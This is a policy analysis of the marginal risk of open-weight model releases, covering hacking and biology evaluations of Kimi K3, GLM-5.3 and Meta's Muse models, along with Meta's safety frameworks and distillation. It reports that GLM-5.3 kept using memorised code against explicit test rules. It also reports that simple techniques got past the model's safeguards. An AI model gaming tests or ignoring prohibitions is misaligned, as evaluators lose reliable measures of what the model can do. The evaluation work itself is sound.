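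In the network attack, called "The Last Ones", the model starts with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models available to the public had already done so, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

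With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who could keep trying would need 22 attempts to have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the goal.

ExploitBench scores also depend on how testers run the benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment. The 2.6-point difference is about a third of K3's lead in the joint assessment and does not put that lead in doubt. But if a developer claimed that two models were equal because their scores were three points apart, the claim would rest on a gap that a change of set-up can produce. The institutes also had to judge K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements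 limited which tests they could run.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks or break into the simulated network. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, which remain on for the public. The comparison therefore shows what the models can do, and the American models' scores are higher than an ordinary criminal could expect to get from them. For someone without special access, a weaker open model that never refuses may be more useful than a stronger closed model that refuses.

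OpenAI retrained gpt-oss before testing it, but none of these evaluators did the same with the models they tested. AISI made no special effort to bring out more of GLM-5.2's or V4 Pro's ability and thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact. Moonshot had not released K3's weights when the joint assessment first appeared, so outsiders could not have retrained it. A developer that retrains its own new model and compares it with these published scores would repeat the main flaw in OpenAI's comparison.

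### GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 four weeks after K3 appeared, but delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.AI reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench (*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3*, 2026), more than double its predecessor's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attacks (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

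Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and benefits if people see open rivals as dangerous, but the Japanese result and Z.AI's own scores also point to a large jump in ability.

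*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. If both models had 410 attempts and each attempt was independent, Mythos Preview was ahead by 1.5 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 points behind to 5.3 points ahead. That would narrowly fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points, which is generous because it is more than a third of either model's success rate. It is fair to describe the models as about equally good on this test, but these figures do not establish that they are equal.

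GLM-5.3 looks less advanced on long attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios based on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route, coordinate several stages and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but it first saw this kind of progress in a closed model, GPT-5.2, which was released eight months before GLM-5.3. Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 appears to be further behind closed models on multi-stage attacks than on individual skills.

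Some of GLM-5.3's success may have come from memory. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, because the model could compare the altered program with the original. It kept doing this even in tests that explicitly prohibited reproducing code from memory. A high score on well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a company's private code. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so this does not necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better relative to them.

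Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied to Anthropic's warning on 6 October. He pointed out that more than a month after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because a month is a short time and investigators may not be able to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine.

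### Biology

AISI's study of the lag and the joint assessment of K3 cover only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than American models did. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how willing the model is to help but not how useful its help would be.

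None of the CAISI or AISI evaluations described here reports how well a recent open model troubleshoots failed experiments, the skill that mattered most in OpenAI's rating of gpt-oss. General science tests are not a substitute for measuring that skill. GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, for example, but GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Indirect evidence suggests that the biology baseline has risen a good deal. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and released GPT-5 a month later. In April 2026, V4 Pro matched GPT-5's general ability by CAISI's measure. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* cites a score for K3 that beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology. The blogger found it "a little concerning" that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risk. Neither result shows that V4 Pro or K3 would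 meet OpenAI's definition of High, because GeneBench-Pro tests data analysis and CAISI's measure does not test help with weapons.

Methods for measuring uplift directly are still unsettled. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking comments on draft guidance until 22 February 2027.

A developer that wanted to repeat OpenAI's biology argument today would have to test the existing open models itself. The results for both its own model and the open ones would then come from the developer, with little outside work to check them against. Governments may have run biology tests and justifiably kept them secret, since detailed results could help an attacker, but the public can't use secret results to judge a developer's claim.

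### A moving standard

A finding that a model adds little to existing open models holds only for the date of the comparison. In June 2026, a developer could have made that argument for a model that scored 24% on ExploitBench. By the end of August, if Z.AI's own figure for GLM-5.3 is right, a developer could have made it for a model that scored 54%, which would be far more useful to an attacker. Z.AI could raise the baseline this way just by publishing GLM-5.3's weights, without anyone having to decide that 54% was acceptable.

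The open models that now serve as the baseline are roughly as capable at exploit development as a model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. A developer that relied only on comparison with these models, without also showing that its own model fell short of High, could now justify releasing a model much more capable than gpt-oss.

The date can also work against a developer. When the joint assessment of K3 came out, Moonshot had announced the weights but not published them, so anyone who cited K3 as an existing open model that week would have been relying on Moonshot's promise to release it. A model that looks like a clear advance one month may also add little the next, so a developer that waits may find that a rival has already released a similar model. Many companies could be that rival. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of Chinese AI and US national security, counts at least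 seven Chinese developers that have released highly capable systems as open weights.

### Distillation

Rivals may not have created the baseline on their own, although the argument from existing models usually assumes they did. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba made the models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss.

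*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones, so a company may still have had no right to use the technique on those models.

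The larger dispute is over how much distillation mattered. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The blogger thezvi thinks Moonshot clearly distilled Anthropic's Claude for Kimi K3, but that this is nowhere near the whole explanation for K3's ability. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model, and its general ability is about what the existing trend for Chinese models would have predicted. Ryan Greenblatt, whom thezvi cites, estimated that K3's initial training was about eight months behind the frontier. Its later training seemed closer, and thezvi thinks distillation helped there.

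K3 may be weak at hacking because of distillation. Claude refuses many hacking requests, so a model trained mainly on Claude's answers would see few good examples of hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also raises distillation as a possible explanation. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models slow the open baseline's progress as well as stopping misuse directly. But K3 may instead be worse at complex reasoning, and GLM-5.3 showed a month later that an open model could become much better at hacking.

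Even if R1 or K3 learned from American models, people, including attackers, can still download it, so a comparison with it still accurately shows what they already have. An accusation from 2026 also can't establish how much distillation contributed to the particular models that OpenAI used in 2025.

When rivals train open models on the answers of American closed models, it is harder to claim that the baseline would have risen whatever American companies did. Suppose a company sells access to a strong closed model, a rival trains an open model on its answers, and the company then cites that open model to show that its own open release adds little. Each statement in the argument may be true, but the company helped to create the baseline it cites, even if it tried to prevent the copying. Closed developers can look for customers who are collecting answers in bulk and cut them off. Once a developer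 publishes a model's weights, anyone can generate as many answers as they like on their own machines and train the next model on them.

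## How did Meta justify its releases from Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark Open?

Meta has released many more open-weight models than OpenAI, but it has seldom published measurements comparing their dangerous abilities with those of models people could already download. Its most detailed evidence about added risk is for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, and comes from comparing people who had the model with people who had only the internet. In April 2026 Meta compared a new model, Muse Spark, with existing open models on steps towards chemical and biological attacks, but it did not release Muse Spark's weights. In October it released the weights of a later version, Muse Spark Open. Meta did not mention any existing open model in the safety section of its announcement of that release.

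Meta's public argument for open release also changed over those two years. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted people to judge a model by what it offered beyond a web search. By 2026 he was arguing mainly about who should hold the power AI brings, which comparing test scores cannot settle.

### Llama 3.1 and the internet

Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on chemical and biological weapons.

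For the hacking study, Meta recruited 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems and half novices. Each person first attempted a simulated attack with the internet but no language model, then a different attack of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama model. Meta found that neither group completed significantly more phases of the attack with Llama.

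In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams had only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance. Experts then scored the plans on four stages: acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Meta found no significant uplift, either overall or when it looked separately at the two larger models or at chemical and biological attacks.

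Neither control group had a rival's AI model, so both studies used a pre-AI baseline. In one respect, this makes Meta's result stronger than OpenAI's later comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. If Llama 3.1 gave people no more help than the internet did, it should also have given no more help than the internet combined with existing AI models. Meta would have needed to compare Llama 3.1 with other models only if it had found uplift over the internet and wanted to show that people could get the same uplift elsewhere.

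As with OpenAI's biology tests, though, the lack of a significant difference may only reflect a small sample. If half of the 31 novices completed a particular phase in each round, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 25 percentage points either way, treating the rounds as independent samples. Meta's interval was probably narrower, because Meta tested the same people twice and counted several phases. It also ran a preliminary weapons study to check that it would have enough participants.

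The design of the hacking study gives some reassurance. All participants used the model in the second round, after some practice, which should have made the model look more helpful than it was. Meta still found no significant uplift, though a slightly harder second challenge could have cancelled out the effect of practice.

Neither study covers what a determined attacker might do with the weights. The paper describes giving the model extra tools, but not retraining it to plan attacks better. OpenAI did that kind of retraining a year later with gpt-oss. The weapons teams also wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making chemical or biological attacks more likely. That conclusion was reasonable for the models as people could use them in 2024, but less so for what attackers could later turn them into.

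### Zuckerberg's case in 2024

Zuckerberg published a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), on the day of the release. He argued that these models learn from information already on the internet, so people judging their harm should start by asking whether a model helps more than a quick Google search. Meta's studies used the same baseline, so measured evidence supported his public argument on this point.

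Zuckerberg's other safety arguments did not rely on what was already available. He expected open models to be safer because more people could examine them. He also thought that governments and large institutions could keep small groups of attackers in check, since everyone would have similar models and the institutions would have far more computing power. On China, he argued that keeping models closed would not work because spies could steal the weights. This resembles the argument from existing models, but it relied on a theft he expected, and nobody can compare a new model with a theft that hasn't happened.

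Mark Zuckerberg presented the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the first open model at the frontier, so he could hardly have argued that an equally good open model was already available. If Meta's studies had found substantial uplift, the company could not have defended the release by pointing to an existing open model.

### "This particular model"

Meta's first safety framework, published in February 2025, allowed that argument. Meta (2025) sorted models into three levels of risk using threat scenarios, such as a small group of unskilled people carrying out the complex laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon. A model was critical if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, which Meta defined as one that "would not occur without this particular model". Meta would stop developing a critical model until it had found adequate safeguards.

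A model might not meet this condition if an equally capable model already exists. Suppose a rival has released model A, which can guide a novice through the whole scenario, and Meta has trained model M, which can do the same. Without M, the novice would use A and the scenario would still occur, so M is not critical. If A did not exist, M would be critical, even though M itself would be unchanged. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary by the Center for AI Policy, asked whether a model fails to "uniquely enable" a scenario when another model would enable it too, and what would happen if a small group of human experts could do the work instead.

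The condition also requires much more than a positive marginal risk. If A gives novices a 10% chance of success and M gives them 20%, releasing M would double the risk from novices who switch to it. But the scenario could still occur without M, so on a literal reading M is not critical.

Meta had a second level, High, that should have applied to such a model. It covered models that gave "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario without fully enabling it, and Meta's rule was not to release them unless safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. But Meta described an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. If the control group had A, and M was no better than A, the study would find almost no uplift. M would then count as moderate risk, and Meta could release it without lowering a safeguard or claiming an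 exception.

Existing models could also affect the framework at two earlier points. Meta considered only outcomes that were "net new", meaning that people could not already bring them about with existing tools and resources. A sufficiently dangerous open model might count as an existing tool, in which case the outcome would drop out of the framework altogether. And in its list of definitions Meta limited the framework to models that exceed the most advanced ones, which would exclude a model that merely equalled them. (The introduction to the same document has "match or exceed", so Meta may not have intended this.)

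The framework allowed these readings but did not require them. Meta had given its own control groups only the internet in 2024, and the framework did not require a stronger baseline. Meta left the final judgement about uplift to senior managers, arguing that the science of testing was not yet advanced enough to define uplift numerically. There is no public evidence that Meta ever cleared a model by pointing to an equally dangerous one.

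### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025, two months after it published the framework. It published much less about their dangerous abilities than it had about Llama 3.1's.

In the model card, Meta wrote that it had used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could help people plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks. It did not report the results. For hacking, it had tested Llama 4 and "peer models" on automating attacks and on finding and exploiting security flaws. It concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable a catastrophe, but it gave no scores and did not name the peer models.

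Outsiders therefore could not tell what baseline Meta had used for Llama 4. DeepSeek-R1 had been available for about three months, and Meta may have compared Llama 4 with it. Or it may have judged that Llama 4 was too weak to be dangerous, which would have made the comparison unnecessary. Either would have been a legitimate reason for release, but the card gave no results that readers could use to check it.

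### What replaced "uniquely enable"

Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it announced Muse Spark. According to the change log, the main standard for High and critical models changed from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to". A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in the outcome.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
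|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models (elsewhere, "match or exceed") | Also those that equal a model Meta has already found dangerous, and any trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Outcomes that count as new | Those people cannot bring about with existing tools and resources | Those people cannot bring about without general-purpose AI |
| Main test | Would the scenario occur without this particular model? | Could the model substantially contribute to the scenario? |
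| Resources for the control group in an uplift study | May include existing AI models | May include existing AI models |
| High | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Critical | Stop development | "Develop with mitigations" |

Most of these changes make it harder for Meta to justify releasing a model by pointing to a rival's. Two models can both be material factors in an attack, so a rival's model no longer clearly exempts Meta's. Meta also now judges whether an outcome is new by what people could do without general-purpose AI, so the outcome can count as new even if a dangerous open model already exists. For hacking, Meta compares an attack's cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI. In 2025 it had compared the cost with black-market prices, which cheap open models could push down.

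The argument could still return in two places. Meta kept the definition of an uplift study in which the control group may have existing AI models, so such a study could again find no uplift from a model that equals its rivals. It also did not specify what a "material" factor is material compared with. Someone could argue that M is not material if attackers would do just as well with A. This would strain the new wording, and would more or less restore the test that Meta had just removed, but Meta did not explicitly rule it out. (The words "uniquely enable" also survive in one of two routes to the critical level, though the reference to "this particular model" is gone.)

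Meta may now deploy a model rated High if it has safeguards. This sounds more lenient than the 2025 framework, but the difference is smaller in practice because that framework also let Meta release a model after reducing its risk to moderate. Reducing risk that far is much harder for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

Meta recognised this difference. It promises to consider attackers who can change a model's behaviour through further training when it tests the safeguards of an open-weight model. When it is considering releasing a model's weights, it also promises to train the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. This is close to OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post that introduced the framework, confirms that the standards apply to both open and closed models.

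### Muse Spark and three unnamed open models

Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Meta had formed less than a year earlier. Meta kept the model closed, but Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rated the model High for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. The model was capable enough that Meta could not rule out a material contribution to an attack, though Meta had not shown that the model would enable one. Meta rated the hacking risk as moderate or lower because the model was far from being able to automate the attacks in the company's threat scenarios.

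Some of the evidence came from tests of what Meta calls high-risk bottlenecks. Meta ran the same tests on three open models, which its summary identifies only by letter.

| Bottleneck test (score) | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

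This is the closest Meta's summaries come to a measured comparison with models people could already download. Model A scored higher than Muse Spark on biological threats and the same on carrying out an operation, while Muse Spark scored 13 points higher on chemical threats. A developer arguing for release of the weights could have claimed that Muse Spark added little in biology, while admitting that it might add something in chemistry.

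Meta did not make that argument, and it rated Muse Spark High even though Model A had done about as well on two of the three tests. Under the 2025 wording, someone could have objected that a biological attack did not depend on "this particular model" if Model A gave the same help. The new standard made that objection much weaker. Meta's ratings did not depend on the bottleneck tests alone, so the results don't show that Model A would also be rated High under Meta's framework. But they are a reason to worry about Model A, which its developer cannot withdraw.

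Meta probably chose open models for these tests because closed ones refuse too many of the questions. It gives that reason for using open models in a separate comparison on social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), where Muse Spark scored 57.3, ahead of Kimi K2.5 (54.0), Qwen3 (47.2) and DeepSeek V3 (41.2). If refusals explain the choice, Meta was not trying to establish a baseline for an open release.

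Meta compared Muse Spark's general scientific ability with that of closed models. Muse Spark scored 49.7 on a virology troubleshooting test, compared with 49.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 46.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 refused so often that Meta left it out of the biology and chemistry results.

Muse Spark scored 55.7 on what appears to be SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens. The retrained gpt-oss had scored 53.6 when OpenAI judged it to be below High. The two-point difference means little because the conditions differed and both companies also considered other tests. Still, the companies reached opposite conclusions about whether their models met a level that both call High, despite fairly similar scores on this test. A developer that cites another company's safety rating for an existing model would therefore need to know how that company set its threshold.

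Meta reduced the risk from Muse Spark to "moderate or lower" with several safeguards. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Even the 98% refusal rate that Meta reported on a set of questions related to biological weapons was for the system running on Meta's own servers.

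Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The safety report gives good grounds for that view, since an open release would have removed most of the protections that made the model acceptable. Under the framework, the chief AI officer has a central role in approving releases, so his judgement carried more weight than an ordinary public comment.

The decision also fitted a change in Zuckerberg's position. In a July 2025 policy letter, he had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta's AI superintelligence breakthrough* reported this as a decision to stop releasing the most advanced models to the public, but the letter was less definite.

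### From a closed model to an open one

Meta updated Muse Spark several times before it released any version's weights:

- 8 April 2026: Muse Spark, closed.
- June: Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode of the same model. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) found the existing safeguards adequate.
- July: Muse Spark 1.1, which outside developers could use through a programming interface.
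- August: Muse Spark 1.2, closed, and Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model.
- September: Muse Spark 1.3. Meta would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- 15 October: Muse Spark Open, with open weights.
- By 21 October: Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, closed.

Muse Spark did not become less dangerous in its first few months. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta kept the High rating for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and could no longer rule out a High rating for hacking. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking puzzles, up from 65.4% for the original. It remained weak on harder tasks, solving 0.8% of those in ExploitGym, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5.

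Meta also used its own previous model as a baseline. It reported that Muse Spark 1.1 was more capable than the original Muse Spark on some biology tests but did not introduce "qualitatively new" chemical or biological risks. This comparison did not remove the High rating. Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower because it had checked that the earlier safeguards still worked and had added others for the programming interface. The report's scorecard includes the original Muse Spark and three closed rivals, but no open models.

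Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open release in the Muse family, published under a permissive licence. The *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. A distilled model this small would normally retain only some of the larger model's abilities. Glimmer may not have counted as "Frontier AI" under Meta's framework, which mainly covers models at least as capable in a dangerous area as ones Meta already worries about. If it did not count, the framework did not require a full safety report for it.

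### Zuckerberg's case in 2026

On 10 August, in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg announced that the company would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He mainly argued that people are safest when no company, government or AI system has far more intelligence at its disposal than everyone else, and he proposed to achieve this by giving everyone access to very capable AI.

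For hacking, Zuckerberg gave the example of a world where only one person has a superintelligent hacking tool and can break into almost anything. If everyone had the tool, he argued, people would use it to find and fix flaws, and systems would become more secure than they are now. He also expected defenders to have more computing power than criminals, and sometimes better models. He had made much the same argument about computing power in 2024, but he no longer used web search as the baseline for judging harm.

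The argument depends on defenders acting in time. An attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw, while the system's owner has to find the flaw, write a fix and install it everywhere. Zuckerberg partly accepted this, since he proposed that AI companies give governments early versions of new models so that governments could secure critical systems before release. That would help the systems governments choose to protect, but probably not a small business that updates its software once a year.

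Zuckerberg was more cautious about biology and called for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He also wrote that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear.

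That adjustment would come too late for an open model, since the version that caused the harm would still be available. Past attacks may also have been rare partly because people lacked the skill to carry them out, so their rarity is limited evidence of how common attacks would be if many more people could get expert help.

In the essay, Zuckerberg discussed foreign rivals mainly as competitors that America should stay ahead of. He warned that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead, and he wanted American open models to be the best in the world. He also defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He did not claim that a particular Meta model was no more dangerous than a particular Chinese one, and he gave no test results.

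This case is in some tension with the argument from existing models. To shift the balance of power, Meta's open models must give people something they did not already have. A developer that says its release adds almost nothing to existing capabilities has less reason to expect such a shift. The two arguments can be consistent if the new model is better at ordinary work but no better at helping with weapons. Showing that requires measuring each ability separately, and the essay does not include such measurements.

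Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta was giving its independent board members the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He would therefore not be the only judge of whether an open release was safe, though this arrangement does not reveal the criteria to outsiders.

### The safety evidence for Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open two months later. The model has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta built it mainly for programming and other long tasks.

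The open weights differ from those of the hosted Muse Spark 1.2. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the open version builds on the August release but has had additional safety training to make it harder to misuse without the filters and monitoring that surround a hosted model. Meta trained the open version and Muse Spark 1.3 from the same base model.

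The extra training should help against people who download the model and ask it for something dangerous. It may help much less against someone who retrains the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta's framework assumes that attackers will try this. PyTorch supplied software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open and for training it by reinforcement learning. Legitimate developers need these tools, but the tools also make an attacker's work easier.

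In the short safety section of *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta reports that it evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". The section does not compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of any existing open model. It also does not mention testing a version retrained to be more dangerous, so the announcement alone does not show whether Meta kept its April promise to run such a test.

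In the April framework, Meta promised to publish a preparedness report in connection with each release of a frontier model, and to update a report promptly when a model moved from closed to open. It also promised to include results for comparable models in these reports. A report published some time after the weights can still satisfy the first two promises, depending on what counts as prompt. But outsiders who found a serious problem in it could no longer persuade Meta to hold the weights back.

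The most important thing for the full evidence to explain is how Muse Spark Open got from High to an acceptable level of risk. Meta had rated both the original model and version 1.1 High in biology and chemistry before safeguards, and it had relied partly on monitoring to make them safe enough. Under the April framework, an open version could pass in a few ways:

1. Meta made the model less capable in those subjects, for example by removing material from its training data, and found that it stayed below High even after an attacker's retraining.
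2. The additional safety training proved hard enough to undo that the model went on refusing.
3. Meta decided that the model was not a "material factor" because attackers could already get the same help from other open models.

The first would be the most convincing, though OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that cutting some biology data may achieve little. The second would be a notable technical advance, given how easily people have removed other models' refusals. The third would be the argument from existing models, which Meta had made harder to use by rewording its framework. Meta did not say in the announcement which of these it relied on, and the framework it cited has a new name, so the framework's tests may also have changed since April.

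Meta prominently called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far. That is a claim about performance, and benchmarks of programming or general reasoning do not measure how much a model helps with weapons. The comparison also omits foreign models, which matter for judging added risk because an attacker can download Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 as easily as an American model. If those models were already as useful to attackers, Muse Spark Open might add little risk despite being a large advance on gpt-oss. Meta would need tests of dangerous abilities to show that.

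Models with equal scores on such tests can still differ in how easy they are to run, and Muse Spark Open is easier to run than some of its rivals. Meta advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with a combined memory of about a terabyte. The model takes up roughly 816 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 1.4 terabytes even compressed to half a byte per parameter. An attacker can rent larger machines, so the advantage isn't decisive, but someone who wants to work privately at home may prefer the smaller model.

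Meta's choice of which models to open seems to depend partly on which other models it has. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) cites a Bloomberg interview in which Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced models, for reasons of security and performance. By then Meta had the more advanced Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. This policy keeps Meta's best model out of attackers' hands, but it sets no fixed limit on what Meta will release, because each new closed model makes the previous one a candidate for opening.

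## Does matching an existing open model mean adding no risk?

Releasing a new open-weight model could add risk even if it gives attackers exactly as much help as one people can already download. Some attackers may not know about the existing model or be able to run it, and others may do better with both models than with either alone. An equal model will usually add less risk than the first one did, but not necessarily none. If each new model is slightly better than the last, a series of releases can make open models dangerous without any one release looking like a large step.

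### The case for releasing an equal model

The argument is strongest when applied to a determined attacker, who will look for the most useful model available. Withholding a second model of equal ability does not reduce that attacker's chance of success. Williams and colleagues criticise the argument but accept its intuitive appeal, since a company may reasonably ask why it should pay for safeguards that don't make the world appreciably safer.

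Withholding the model also has disadvantages. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) emphasises the model's value to smaller organisations and emerging markets that may lack the budget for closed models, and to companies that want to keep their data on their own machines. OpenAI also avoided directly training the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before answering, hoping researchers would use the model to study how to detect misbehaviour. Holding it back would have deprived all these users without hindering a determined attacker. It would also have helped rivals, when OpenAI wanted American open models to help spread what it called "democratic AI rails".

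A careful developer's model may even reduce harm if people use it instead of a less careful developer's model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, so its release makes casual misuse a little harder when people use it unmodified instead of a model that refuses less.

But this last benefit depends on a different kind of attacker, one who uses whatever model is popular or convenient. A determined attacker ignores the safer model or strips out its refusals. Some of the less determined attackers would never have managed to run the existing model. Both kinds of attacker exist, so the two arguments can both be partly right. However, a developer should not assume attackers are resourceful when estimating the risk it adds and lazy when estimating the risk it removes.

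### GovAI's three conditions

Williams and colleagues at GovAI set out conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival's without changing the risk of misuse. The conditions also apply to publishing weights.

1. Attackers know about the existing model. Williams and colleagues call this questionable, because information about what the model can do may not be public.
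2. Attackers can switch to it with little trouble. They call this questionable too, though they think switching is probably cheap in most cases.
3. Attackers gain nothing by using both models together. They think this is unlikely to hold.

An attacker who doesn't know which model is most useful may pick a famous one. OpenAI arranged for more than a dozen cloud and software companies to offer the gpt-oss models at launch, and Microsoft prepared a version of the smaller model for Windows computers. Someone who had never heard of Moonshot AI could therefore easily have come across gpt-oss.

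Some attackers do compare models. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a hacking campaign in which the attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek and made limited use of other AI tools. Unit 42 thought the attacker was probably still assessing the available tools. But hackers are more likely to follow AI news than a novice who wants to make a pathogen. The first condition is therefore probably safer to assume in hacking than in biology, the only area in which OpenAI made the comparison.

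### How much easier is gpt-oss to run than Kimi K2?

How hard it is to switch models depends partly on the hardware they need, and gpt-oss needs far less than Kimi K2, one of the three open models OpenAI compared it with. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. The *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* from vLLM, a popular program for running models, lists 16 GPUs as the smallest set-up on which Kimi K2 can handle long texts. vLLM's makers adapted the guide partly from Moonshot AI's own instructions.

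Attackers can rent this hardware. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running the much larger Kimi K3 on 32 GPUs for $64 an hour, or $2 per GPU. The table applies that price to the other models, assuming each GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Model | Set-up | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | A device with 16 GB of memory | None needed |
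| gpt-oss-120b | 1 GPU | $2 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 GPUs | $32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 GPUs | $64 |

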